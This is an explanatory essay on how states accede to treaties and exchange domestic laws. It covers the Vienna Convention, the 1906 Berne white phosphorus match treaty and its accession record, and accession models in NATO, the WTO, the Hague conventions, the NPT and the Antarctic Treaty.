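# Accession by Non-Signatories and the Exchange of Domestic Laws in International Agreements

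## How a state becomes bound by a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Many treaties therefore contain an accession clause, which lets states that did not sign the treaty join it later, usually by sending a formal notice to the government or organisation that keeps the text. These clauses matter because a ban on a product, for example, loses much of its force if manufacturers can move to a country that never agreed to it. Some treaties also contain a law-sharing duty, which requires each party to send the text of its domestic laws on the treaty's subject to the other parties or to a common office. This helps the parties see what each government has enacted to keep its promises, which is otherwise difficult because each government uses its own statutes and regulations, written in its own language.

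The 1906 treaty against white phosphorus in matches contained rules on accession by non-signatories and on the exchange of domestic laws. Drafters could include both in an agreement on AI compute (the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the computation done on them). In any such treaty, these rules depend on the general law governing how states take on duties to each other.

Most of that law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 4, the Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them, so it does not govern the match treaty directly. It also does not bind every state. The United Nations' status table for the Convention listed 118 parties in April 2026, and Seychelles became the 119th on 29 May. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but its government accepts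 parts of it as a record of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

### The third-state rule

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 2 defines a "third state" as any state that is not a party, and a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. Even a state that signed a treaty is still a third state if it never ratified it, as is the case with the United States and the Convention itself.

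The rule came from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the draft. Its 1966 text contains the identical sentence, and lets an obligation arise for an outside state only if the parties intend this and the state has expressly accepted it. The final Article 35 also requires the acceptance to be in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because under Article 36 an outside state is presumed to assent unless it indicates otherwise. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind outside states by becoming custom. But custom depends on how states in general behave, and no group of parties can create it by a vote. A new ban with a definite starting date therefore requires the agreement of the outside states it is meant to bind.

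### Signing first and ratifying later

Article 11 lists the ways a state can express consent, including signature, ratification and accession, and allows any other means the states agree on. Two routes matter most for treaties among many states.

The longer route starts with signature. The treaty names a place and usually a period for signing, and a state that signs is called a signatory. Under some treaties signature alone is binding, but the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, describes this as rare among multilateral treaties. Normally a state signs subject to ratification, the later act by which it confirms that it is bound. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and to pass an implementing law, a domestic law or regulation that gives effect to the treaty. After any vote in parliament, even one the constitution calls "ratification",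 the state must still deliver a formal document, the instrument of ratification, at the international level.

A state that has signed a treaty generally faces no deadline for ratifying it. Nigeria and Brazil signed the Vienna Convention on the same day in May 1969, but Nigeria ratified it that July and Brazil in 2009. Fifteen signatories have not ratified it.

Signing has one legal effect in the meantime. Article 18 obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This obligation is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty. The Convention does not list the forbidden acts, but a signatory to a ban on some chemical could probably go on producing it at its usual rate while its parliament deliberated. Building a stockpile large enough to make the ban pointless would be much harder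 to defend.

### Joining in a single act

Accession is the shorter route because a state that did not sign the treaty expresses its consent by delivering a single document, an instrument of accession. Older treaties call this act adhesion. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification. If a state that never signed sends an "instrument of ratification", the Secretary-General of the United Nations treats it as an accession and informs the state.

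No state has a general right to accede to a treaty. Article 15 allows accession where the treaty provides for it, where the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or where all the parties agree to it afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is the depositary for a number of nuclear treaties, omits the second case in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, which says accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all parties later consent. If a treaty has no accession clause and the negotiators reached no understanding about later members, a single party can keep an applicant out. An accession clause lets the drafters decide in advance whether a party should have that power.

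Most parties to the Vienna Convention itself joined by accession. Of its 119 parties, 81 acceded and 30 ratified; the other eight are successor states, such as Slovakia and Croatia, that took over a predecessor's position. Even Austria, which hosted the conference, did not sign and acceded in 1979. The high proportion of accessions partly reflects the short period for signature, which closed in April 1970 after less than a year, so other treaties will not necessarily have the same ratio. Accessions counted alongside ratifications towards the 35 instruments the Convention needed to enter into force, and Togo's accession on 28 December 1979 started the final thirty-day wait.

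Article 18 obliges a state not to defeat a treaty's purpose before the treaty binds it, but this duty begins only when the state signs or expresses its consent to be bound. A non-signatory has done neither until it deposits its instrument of accession. Its government can announce that it plans to accede, debate the plan for three years and license new factories throughout, all without breaching the treaty. A signatory would be under the duty while it debated ratification. Negotiators who worry that non-signatories will rush to increase production before acceding therefore have to address this in the treaty's text.

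A state that joins a treaty late largely accepts its existing terms. If the parties have amended the treaty, Article 40 makes the new state a party to the amended version unless that state expresses a different intention. But it can attach a reservation on the same terms as a state that ratifies. A reservation is a statement that excludes or modifies a provision as it applies to that state. Article 19 rules out a reservation if the treaty prohibits it or if it would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty does not mention reservations, a state could therefore accept a ban and try to opt out of the duty to share its laws.

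### The depositary

A depositary receives these documents and informs the other states. Under Article 76, the depositary may be one or more states, an international organisation or the organisation's chief administrative officer. The Secretary-General of the United Nations was the depositary for over 550 multilateral treaties in 2012. When states negotiate a treaty outside any organisation, the government that hosted the conference customarily takes the role.

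Under Article 77, the depositary keeps the original text, receives signatures, instruments and other communications, and informs the parties and the states entitled to join. It also checks that the documents it receives are in due and proper form, for instance that the right person signed them. It must act impartially. The listed functions do not include judging whether a state is keeping its promises. If a state disputes how the depositary has handled a document, the depositary refers the matter to the states concerned or to the competent body of the organisation.

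Under Article 16, an instrument establishes consent when states exchange it, when a state deposits it with the depositary, or, if the states have so agreed, when a state notifies the other contracting states or the depositary of it. The instrument takes effect on receipt, so if a president signs an instrument of accession in one month and a courier delivers it in the next, it establishes consent only on delivery.

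A state can consent to a treaty on one day and become bound by it on a later one. By default, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a state that joins a treaty already in force is bound from the day its consent is established, but most modern treaties set their own interval. If the depositary received an accession on 1 October 2029, the state would become a party that same day under the 1967 Protocol on the status of refugees. For accession to the Vienna Convention itself, the date would be 31 October, the thirtieth day after deposit. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, it would be 1 December, the first day of the month after the sixtieth day following deposit.

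### Two meanings of "notification"

In treaty texts, "notification" can mean either the notice by which a state joins or the message by which a party supplies information. The two are easy to confuse because both go to the depositary and a state sometimes sends them together. For example, a state joining the 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism must at the same time notify the Secretary-General of the jurisdiction it has established over the offences the convention covers.

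The notice of joining creates the legal relationship. As the United Nations explains, it must state unambiguously that the government intends to be bound, and it must be signed by the head of state, the head of government, the foreign minister or someone whom one of them has formally empowered. A message that supplies information needs no such signature, since it only carries out a duty that the treaty imposes. A party that fails to send its laws is still a party, though in breach of one of its duties, and an outside state does not become a party just by sending a complete set of its laws. The word "accession" is best kept for the act of joining, and "filing" for the legal text or report that a party sends under a law-sharing duty.

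Article 78 of the Vienna Convention treats a notification to a depositary as made when the depositary receives it, but as received by the other states only once the depositary has informed them. The article covers only notifications under the Convention itself, so drafters who want the same rule for filings under their own treaty should include it in the text. Otherwise, a party that files on the last day may face a dispute over whether it was late.

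### From outsider to party

A hypothetical treaty bans the manufacture and sale of a toxic solvent. It needs ten instruments to enter into force, uses the Vienna Convention's thirty-day rule, and requires each state to file its implementing law within six months of becoming a party. Morland, an imaginary state with a solvent industry, does not sign the treaty but decides to join two years later.

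| Date | Event | Morland's duties from that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States adopt the text and open it for signature until 31 December; Morland does not sign | None |
| 1 June 2028 | The treaty enters into force for its first ten parties | None |
| 10 September 2029 | Morland's foreign minister signs an instrument of accession | None |
| 1 October 2029 | The depositary receives the instrument | Not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
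| 31 October 2029 | The treaty enters into force for Morland, which becomes a party | To observe the ban, and to file its implementing law within six months |
| 30 April 2030 | The six months end | Without a filing by this date, Morland is in breach |

The entry for 1 October is slightly uncertain. Article 18 extends the interim duty to a state that has consented, "pending the entry into force of the treaty", which could refer only to a treaty's first entry into force. This treaty has been in force among other states since 2028, so on that reading the duty would not cover Morland's thirty days. Reading the phrase to cover them fits the article's purpose better, and a careful government would follow that reading.

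From 31 October, Article 26 requires Morland to perform the treaty in good faith. Under Article 28, the treaty does not apply to earlier acts, so a Morland factory's sale of solvent it made and sold in 2028 is not a breach, but a sale in November 2029 is, even if the solvent comes from old stock. If Morland had signed in December 2027 and ratified on 1 October 2029, the ban and the filing duty would have started on the same dates, but the interim duty would have applied to it for nearly two years longer.

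The treaty's effect inside Morland depends on its constitution. Some states, such as Norway, need a statute to give a treaty effect in domestic law. In such a state, the treaty binds the government towards other states from the date it enters into force, but companies and courts have no new rule to follow until the legislature passes an implementing law. If the constitution makes treaties part of domestic law directly, courts can apply a sufficiently precise ban once the treaty is in force, though penalties and inspections often still need legislation.

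Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform. If Morland needs a statute, it would be wise for its government to have one ready before sending the instrument, because after 1 October it has thirty days.

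## The 1906 match treaty, which had both rules

The imaginary solvent treaty closely resembles a real one. On 26 September 1906, seven European states signed a convention in Berne that banned matches made with white phosphorus. It both allowed non-signatories to accede and required the parties to exchange their relevant domestic laws.

### The disease and the fear of banning alone

White phosphorus, also called yellow phosphorus, is a poison that lets a match strike on almost any surface. Match makers first used phosphorus in Vienna in 1833, according to *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers* (Stockman, 1899). Workers dipped wooden splints into a heated mixture and left them to dry in a heated chamber. They inhaled the vapour or got the moist mixture on their skin, according to *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023). Some of them, often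 young women, lost pieces of their jawbone as it began to die. A Vienna doctor published the first nine cases in 1845, and five of the patients died.

Chemists had a harmless alternative long before the treaty. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, an 1865 medical note, reported that red phosphorus would light when combined with chlorate of potash, and concluded that no obstacle to a legal ban remained. But if one country banned white phosphorus by itself, its manufacturers risked losing trade to foreign competitors who still used it.

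Switzerland had been trying since 1881 to get industrial countries to agree on common labour rules. A private body, the International Association for Labour Legislation, took up the effort and opened an office in Basel in May 1901. It began with the two questions on which agreement seemed least difficult, white phosphorus and night work by women in industry. At its request, the Swiss government called a conference in Berne in May 1905. This history comes from a Belgian government memorandum, Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de internationale Overeenkomst betreffende verboden nachtarbeid* (1907).

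The delegates drafted a ban, but Hansard (1905), the record of the British Parliament, records that they made it conditional on the assent of every state represented and of Japan, a major producer that had not attended. That condition was never met. When diplomats returned to Berne in September 1906, Belgium declined to sign for this reason, and Austria, Hungary, Spain, Britain, Portugal and Sweden did not sign either. Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the match treaty. All fourteen states signed the convention on night work the same day.

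### What the articles required

The British government printed the treaty's full text, which has only six articles, in *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (UK Treaty Series, 1909).

Article 1 requires the parties to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches in their territories. It does not mention exports. A party that stopped making these matches would soon have none to export, although a merchant could still ship old stock abroad without putting the government in breach. The import ban applies equally to matches from parties and non-parties.

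Article 2 makes each state responsible for the administrative measures needed to apply the treaty strictly. Its law-sharing duty requires each government to send the others, through diplomatic channels, its present and future laws and regulations on the subject, together with reports on how it applies them. The article sets no deadline, form or language. It also names no office to collect the texts, so each government has to send its filing to every other party separately. With *n* parties, one full round takes *n*(*n* − 1) deliveries, compared with *n* if each government filed with a common office. These separate deliveries number 42 for the seven signatories and 870 for thirty parties.

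The night-work convention has almost the same clause, but it specifies "periodic" reports. The match treaty omits the word, so a government that never wrote a report could argue that it had none to send.

Article 5 allows non-signatories to declare their accession "by an act addressed to the Swiss Federal Council", the Swiss government, which then informs the other parties. Any state may join, and the existing parties do not vote on accessions. Under Article 3, the treaty covers a colony only if the governing country sends a separate notice for it.

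Article 4 gave the signatories until 31 December 1908 to deposit their ratifications, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1912, three years after the Swiss government closed the record of deposits. A state that acceded later had to wait five years from its own notice. Norway, for example, gave notice on 10 July 1914 and became bound on 10 July 1919. The wait applied to the whole treaty, so until 1919 Norway had no duty to ban the matches or to send anyone its laws. Under the night-work convention, latecomers waited only as long as signatories, which was two years for most industries.

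Article 6 allowed a party to withdraw on one year's notice, but not until five years after the record of ratifications had closed. That date was the same for every party, so accession was a fairly weak commitment on paper. A state that acceded in 1921 could have given notice in 1922 and left in 1923, three years before the ban would have applied to it.

### How Britain joined

In 1900, the British Home Secretary could have banned white phosphorus but instead chose special factory rules on ventilation, cleanliness and inspection. Britain's delegates abstained in Berne in 1905 and declined to sign in 1906. When a member of Parliament asked why, Herbert Gladstone, then Home Secretary, replied that the reasons were too long to give in an answer and promised a paper, according to Hansard (1906).

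The House of Lords debated those grounds in April 1907, after a worker at a match factory in Gloucester died of the disease. Hansard (1907) records that the government was willing to join only if every other country that exported white phosphorus matches did the same. The Earl of Lytton objected that this promise was worth little. The United States was one of the exporters, and he said its constitution prevented the federal government from binding the individual states to such an agreement. He also pointed out that Bryant and May, one of the best-known British manufacturers, already made every kind of match the public wanted without white phosphorus.

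Earl Beauchamp answered for the government that the special rules were working. In their first five years there had been five cases, two of them fatal, and none in 1906. The man in Gloucester had worked in an Irish match factory for twelve years before the rules existed, so he had probably contracted the disease there. Beauchamp also noted that Sweden, Spain, Portugal, Belgium, Austria-Hungary, Norway and Japan shared Britain's position. The Home Office had also raised practical objections, including more work for customs officers and more expensive matches.

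Fifteen months later, in July 1908, the government introduced a bill to ban the matches, although the disease had not become more common. In December 1908, Beauchamp told the Lords that all the match manufacturers in the country would now accept a ban on white phosphorus if the law also kept out foreign matches made with it, as Hansard (1908) reports. Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes in 1907 (a gross is 144). About 6 million gross were safety matches, and Beauchamp thought that most of the rest contained white phosphorus.

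Patents were the other obstacle. A few firms owned the rights to the safer processes for strike-anywhere matches, and a ban could have left their competitors with nothing to make. According to the Commons debate in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, Gladstone persuaded the owners to license their patents at a nominal price, and the bill gave the Board of Trade power to secure reasonable terms. Some members were still doubtful, including the Earl of Ronaldshay, who argued that nine of the ten factories using white phosphorus had not had a case in five years and that Britain would gain nothing material from the treaty. He also wanted another year for grocers to sell their stocks, which they bought in bulk to get their own names on the wrappers. The government had already postponed the ban on sales to 1911 and refused to delay it further.

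The Irish Statute Book's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (1908) is dated 21 December 1908. Its third section added the matches to the list of prohibited imports. On 28 December, the British chargé d'affaires in Berne, H. B. Brooke, wrote to the Swiss president. Acting on telegraphed instructions from the Foreign Secretary, he gave notice of accession under Article 5 and limited it to the United Kingdom itself. The Swiss government acknowledged the note on 5 January 1909 and sent a copy to the other states the same day.

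Britain had thus dropped its demand that every exporter join. Japan and the United States were still outside the treaty. Whatever they did, the import ban now protected British manufacturers in their home market, but not in export markets.

### The record of accessions

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* has 48 entries for the treaty: 7 ratifications, 29 accessions and 12 successions by newly independent states. It records no withdrawals.

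The figure of 29 overstates how many outside governments decided to join. The Tractatenblad's *Internationaal Verdrag nopens het verbod van het gebruik van witte (gele) phosphorus* (1969), an older official list, shows that five of the accessions were notices that Britain or France sent under Article 3 for territories: South Africa, Canada, India, Australia and the French zone of Morocco.

| Period | Accessions in the register | Notices from Britain or France for a territory | Remainder |
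|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–1914 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1915–1918 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1919–1929 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| 1930–1939 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1940–1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960–1969 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 5 | 24 |

The three states in the first row are Britain, Spain and Norway. Côte d'Ivoire, one of the three in the 1960s, looks more like a case of succession, because the register lists it as bound from its independence in 1960 rather than from five years after its 1968 notice.

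Italy signed the treaty in 1906 but deposited its ratification in July 1910, eighteen months after the deadline. The register still lists Italy as ratifying, but the 1969 list places it among the accessions. The treaty bound Italy only in July 1915, after the five-year wait meant for non-signatories.

The register also omits at least one party, New Zealand. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *International Convention for the Prohibition of the Use of White (Yellow) Phosphorous* dates the country's accession to 27 November 1911 and shows the treaty as still in force for it.

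When colonies became independent, not all of their governments accepted the notices that the colonial powers had given for them. Ten of the twelve successions came from former British and French colonies between 1966 and 1986. But Indonesia told the Swiss government in 1967 that it did not consider itself bound by the Dutch notice of 1910. Israel also rejected Britain's notice for Palestine, then acceded itself in 1968.

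### Why states joined when they did

The five-year delay could have attracted states by giving their industries time to adjust, or it could have encouraged them to put off the decision. There is little evidence that it attracted them. All seven states that Beauchamp listed as staying out in 1907 could have used the delay, but only Spain and Norway joined before the First World War. Portugal is still not in the register. Britain did not need the delay, since its bill set 1 January 1910 as the starting date, nearly four years before the treaty bound it on 28 December 1913.

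The delay also gave states no reason to hurry. The five years ran from each state's own notice, so a government that joined in 1921 got as long to adjust as one that joined in 1909. A fixed date for all latecomers would have discouraged waiting, since states that joined later would have had less time to adjust. We cannot tell from the record how many states would have joined under such a rule.

Most of the accessions came after the war and are commonly attributed to the newly founded International Labour Organization (ILO). Its first conference, in Washington, adopted the non-binding *White Phosphorus Recommendation, 1919* (1919) on 28 November 1919, asking member states to join the Berne treaty. Britain sent its notices for India and Australia a month later. In March 1924, the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that thirteen countries had followed the recommendation,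 compared with ten that had ratified before the war. These numbers match the official lists if we leave out the British dominions before 1914 and include the Free City of Danzig, which joined in 1921 but no longer appears in the register.

The timing fits, but the peace settlement also affected accessions. Article 20 of the *Treaty Between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Czecho-Slovakia* (1919), printed in the UK Treaty Series, required Czechoslovakia to join the match convention within twelve months, and it did so in April 1921. Hungary made a similar promise in Article 223 of the Treaty of Trianon, which the online library Project Rastko reproduces, but that article set no deadline and Hungary did not join until November 1925. Other joiners, such as Poland, Finland and Estonia, had not been independent before the war and so could not have acceded earlier. The war may also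 have delayed some accessions, as there were none between September 1914 and December 1919.

Sweden, Belgium, Japan and China are better evidence for the ILO's influence, because all four could have joined before the war and none was a defeated or newly created state. But Belgium may also have been responding to Japan's accession. It had refused to sign in 1906 partly because Japan was absent, and it acceded in December 1922, fourteen months after Japan did. The recommendation may have helped mainly by getting several competitors to act at about the same time, which the 1905 conference had tried and failed to do.

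Cheap substitutes explain less about the timing. Red phosphorus had been known for decades before 1906, and Bryant and May had replaced white phosphorus entirely by 1907, yet few states joined the treaty in the following years. The substitutes made a ban affordable if manufacturers could license them, but they did not remove governments' worry about foreign competition.

The import ban dealt with that worry more directly, at least in Britain, where manufacturers made the ban their condition for supporting the law. Each new party also closed its market to white phosphorus matches, which may have given exporters elsewhere less reason to keep making them. This could help explain why Japan and Sweden eventually joined, but confirming it would take figures on where they exported their matches before and after each market closed.

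### The United States

The United States never joined, though it hosted the conference that adopted the 1919 recommendation. *Annotations* (1910), a note in the British medical weekly *The Hospital*, called the United States practically the only large commercial country that had not legislated against white phosphorus. J. B. Andrews, an investigator for the American Association for Labor Legislation, had found records of forty cases of phossy jaw at one of the best factories, and three others had reported eighty-two. The note put the extra cost of safe phosphorus at no more than 5 per cent.

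In 1912, Congress taxed white phosphorus matches heavily enough to make them unprofitable. A tax avoided the constitutional difficulty Lytton had described, because Congress could tax the matches without claiming a general power to regulate factories inside the states. The domestic effect was close to that of Article 1. But because the United States had not joined the Berne treaty, Congress could repeal the tax without giving the parties a year's notice, and the government had no duty to send them the text of the law or reports on how it worked. A count of accessions would therefore miss one of the largest countries to stop making the matches.

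### Whether governments exchanged their laws

The law-sharing duty is much less well documented than the accessions. The British papers of 1909 contain Brooke's note, the Swiss reply and the text of the treaty, but no copy of the Act that Parliament had passed a week before the note. Britain was not in breach, since Article 2 did not bind it until the end of 1913. The Dutch lists give the day on which each state joined but have no entry for laws or reports. None of these records shows a filing under Article 2.

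This does not prove that governments ignored the duty. The treaty sent notices of accession through the Swiss government, which passed them on to every party, so other governments could keep complete lists. But laws went from one foreign ministry to another, so finding any that governments did exchange would mean searching the diplomatic archives of several dozen states.

In its 1907 memorandum, the Belgian government told parliament that the corresponding clause in the night-work convention provided supervision while respecting each state's independence and sovereignty. Legislators also wanted to know what other countries had done. During the British debate in 1908, the former Home Secretary, Aretas Akers-Douglas, asked what Japan and the United States had done about white phosphorus, and the printed record contains no reply. Article 2 would not have provided the answer, because neither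 country was a party.

Such texts would most likely have been gathered at the association's office in Basel, the International Labour Office, which published a bulletin of labour laws from many countries. But the treaty gave the office no role, and its staff could collect statutes from official gazettes without any government's help. A match law in the bulletin would show that the office had obtained the text, but not that a government had sent it to the other parties under Article 2.

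## Who may join later, and on what terms

Any state could join the match treaty, though those that joined late waited longer before it bound them. Many other treaties are open to fewer states. Each treaty's negotiators decide which states may join later and whether existing parties have a say. They can also give newcomers fewer rights than the founders.

### Open to every state or to a list

The widest accession clauses admit any state. Article 86 of the 1990 convention on the rights of migrant workers, for example, makes it "open to accession by any State". A government joins, without a vote by the existing parties, by depositing its instrument of accession with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and the convention binds it three to four months later. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a guide for drafters, notes that negotiators often choose this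 wording when they want every country to take part, as in treaties on disarmament, human rights and the environment.

Other clauses list the kinds of state that may join. Article 83 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows accession "by any State belonging to any of the categories mentioned in article 81". Those categories cover members of the United Nations, its specialised agencies (such as the World Health Organization) or the International Atomic Energy Agency, and parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly can invite any other state to join.

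A state on the list can join as easily as it could under a fully open clause. Today almost every state is on the list, because almost every state belongs to the United Nations. In the 1950s and 1960s, however, the choice between the two wordings decided whether several governments could join.

### Which governments count as states

If a treaty is open to "any State", the depositary needs to know whether a document comes from a state. During the Cold War, Germany, Korea and Vietnam each had a communist and a non-communist government, and many countries recognised only one of the two. If the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, had accepted an accession from East Germany, he would have treated it as a state against the wishes of West Germany and its allies, but if he had refused, he would have sided with West Germany. He said several times that he had no authority to decide such questions.

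A list like the one in Article 81, known as the "Vienna formula", spared him the decision because he only had to check who belonged to which organisation. But in practice it favoured Western allies. West Germany, South Korea and South Vietnam were not members of the United Nations, but they could join treaties that used the formula because they belonged to specialised agencies. For most of this period, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam belonged to none of the listed organisations, so they could join only if the General Assembly invited them. The Soviet Union and its allies therefore pressed for an "all states" formula, arguing that treaties of general concern should be open to everyone.

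The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is open to "all states". Its negotiators avoided having to settle which governments counted as states by naming three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and letting a state deposit its instrument of ratification or accession with any of them. East Germany ratified through Moscow in October 1969, so Washington and London did not have to receive a document from a government they did not recognise.

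The dispute eased in 1973, when both German states joined the United Nations. That December, the General Assembly adopted an understanding that, for treaties with an "all states" clause, the Secretary-General would follow the Assembly's practice on who counted as a state and ask for its opinion in doubtful cases. Statehood remained a political question, but an assembly of governments now decided it instead of an official. The Assembly had already given such guidance on Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam in November.

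According to the United Nations guide, this made the Vienna formula unnecessary. Negotiators nevertheless used a version of it in the 1992 climate convention, and a dispute soon arose over whether one signatory qualified under it. After four republics left Yugoslavia, the remaining two, Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to be still the same state and therefore still a member of the United Nations. On that basis, the Secretary-General accepted their signature of the climate convention in June 1992 and their ratification in September 1997.

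In 2000, a new government in Belgrade gave up the claim, and Yugoslavia entered the United Nations as a new member. The Secretary-General then concluded that it had not belonged to the organisation or its agencies when it signed and ratified, so he voided both acts. Yugoslavia acceded in March 2001. Under the formula, the dispute was about whether Yugoslavia was a member rather than whether it was a state, and it still took more than eight years to settle.

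### By invitation

Some treaties allow a state to join only after the existing parties invite it. Article 10 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, which founded NATO, allows the parties to invite another European state "by unanimous agreement". The state must be able to further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. An invited state becomes a party by depositing its instrument of accession with the United States government.

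The parties to the North Atlantic Treaty have good reason to be careful about admitting new members, because Article 5 commits them to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each new member adds to the territory they have promised to defend. In practice, they draw up a separate protocol for each accession, and every party has to ratify it, so a single parliament can delay a new member that all the others want. Finland and Sweden applied together in May 2022. Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden did not join until March 2024 because Turkey and Hungary delayed ratifying its protocol.

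A veto also lets a party pursue demands that have little to do with the treaty. In 2008, Greece blocked Macedonia's invitation to join NATO because it objected to the country's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. The country agreed in 2018 to call itself North Macedonia and joined in 2020. A two-thirds vote would prevent this, but it could oblige a party to defend a state it had voted to keep out, which is a serious objection for a military alliance. The objection matters less if the treaty mainly restricts what each state does at home, though the Council of Europe's convention on AI also requires its parties' unanimous consent before some outside states can be invited.

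### On negotiated terms

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, negotiates the terms of entry with each applicant. Article XII of its founding agreement allows a state to accede "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". A customs territory that controls its own external trade can also apply, which is how Taiwan became a member under the name Chinese Taipei. The article requires approval by two-thirds of the members. In practice, as The Indian Express' *How countries join the WTO* explains, the members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an applicant.

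An application to the WTO goes to a working party, which any member may join. The working party examines the applicant's trade laws, and where these conflict with WTO rules, the applicant must amend them or pass new ones. Meanwhile, the applicant negotiates with individual members over how far it will open its markets to their goods and services. Whatever it concedes to one member applies to all. The working party puts the results into a package for the whole membership to approve. The applicant becomes a member thirty days after it notifies the WTO that it has ratified the terms.

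Ethiopia began the process of joining the WTO in 2003. By its working party's eighth meeting in November 2026, it had signed 11 of the 17 market-access agreements it was negotiating, according to the WTO (2026). Members welcomed its progress but wanted further legislation, and the organisation invited them to send more written questions by 8 December. Ethiopia also reported reviewing more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). WTO members see an applicant's laws before they admit it and can insist on changes, whereas the match treaty required a government to send its laws only after it had become bound.

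Joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) takes a long time. Since 1995, 38 members have joined under Article XII, including China, Russia, Tonga and Vanuatu, and a WTO database lists their commitments. The Kyrgyz Republic took just under three years to join, and Seychelles took almost twenty. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, puts the average at about 10.5 years, and at almost 13 for the least developed countries.

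Even these averages understate how long a new applicant can expect to wait, because they leave out governments that have not finished. UNCTAD counts 22 governments still negotiating, on average 19.5 years after they started. If all of them joined at once, the average for the 60 accessions would rise to almost 14 years. In the WTO's annual report on accessions (2022), the Director-General said she was concerned that the members had not completed an accession for more than five years. Comoros and Timor-Leste ended that gap when they joined in August 2024.

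But applicants cause some of the delay themselves. Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 and was still negotiating in November 2026, with agricultural support and several laws among the unsettled issues. According to the WTO (2026), the negotiations had paused for 15 years before they resumed in July 2020. Bosnia and Herzegovina had only a few issues left in 2021, when political turmoil at home stopped it from adopting the remaining laws. The averages therefore measure the time from application to accession, which is often much longer than the time spent negotiating.

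### Accession that binds only some pairs of states

A treaty can also let each existing party decide whether the treaty will apply between it and a newcomer. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which drafts treaties on cross-border legal matters, has used two versions of this rule.

Under the 1961 Apostille Convention, parties accept a standard certificate, called an apostille, as proof that the signature and seal on a foreign public document are genuine. Article 12 gives each party six months to object after the depositary, the Dutch foreign ministry, notifies it of an accession. Sixty days after that period ends, the convention takes effect between the new party and every party that has not objected. China acceded in March 2023, and the convention entered into force for it on 7 November. India had objected, so the convention did not apply between the two countries, and documents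 taken from one to the other still needed the older series of stamps from ministries and consulates.

The Hague Conference's 1980 Child Abduction Convention requires parties to return children wrongfully taken from another party's territory. Under Article 38, an accession has effect only between the acceding state and the parties that declare they accept it. For each accepting party, the convention enters into force with the acceding state on the first day of the third month after that party's declaration. Requiring acceptance makes sense because a court that sends a child abroad relies on the other country's courts and officials to protect the child.

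The two rules differ in how they treat a party that does nothing. Suppose a new state accedes to a treaty with 100 parties. Five parties distrust it enough to object, 60 are willing to send a letter accepting it, and the other 35 never decide. The newcomer has treaty relations with the 95 parties that don't object under the Apostille rule, but only with the 60 that accept it under the Child Abduction rule.

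Both rules work because each state owes its duties to other states individually. A ban on production cannot work this way. Britain could not have closed its white phosphorus factories with respect to Germany while keeping them open with respect to Spain. But a party could accept a particular newcomer as bound by the ban and still refuse to share confidential information with it or give it easier trade.

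### Unequal terms for latecomers

Accession normally puts a newcomer in the same position as a state that ratified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an exception because it divides its parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other party must do without nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of its nuclear material.

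Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state's status depends on when it first exploded a nuclear device, not on when it joins. China and France stayed outside for more than twenty years, then acceded in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never signed. Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, have not signed either. All three could join without anyone's permission, but only as states without nuclear weapons, and they would have to give up any they had. South Africa did this, dismantling its six nuclear weapons before it acceded in July 1991.

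To admit India with its weapons, the parties would have to amend the treaty. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The fixed date prevents a state from improving its terms by waiting. If the treaty recognised any state that had tested a weapon by the time it joined, a government could test one and then accede with the privileges of the original five. But the terms are hardest to accept for the states whose membership would matter most. More than 70 states have acceded, but most had no weapons to give up, so their accession is weak evidence that states with weapons would accept unequal terms.

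Under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, states that join later can earn equal rights. Article XIII allows any member of the United Nations to join, while any other state needs the consent of all the parties entitled to vote. Under Article IX, a state that accedes can vote on how the parties manage Antarctica only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" there, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The twelve original signatories keep their votes whether or not they do research.

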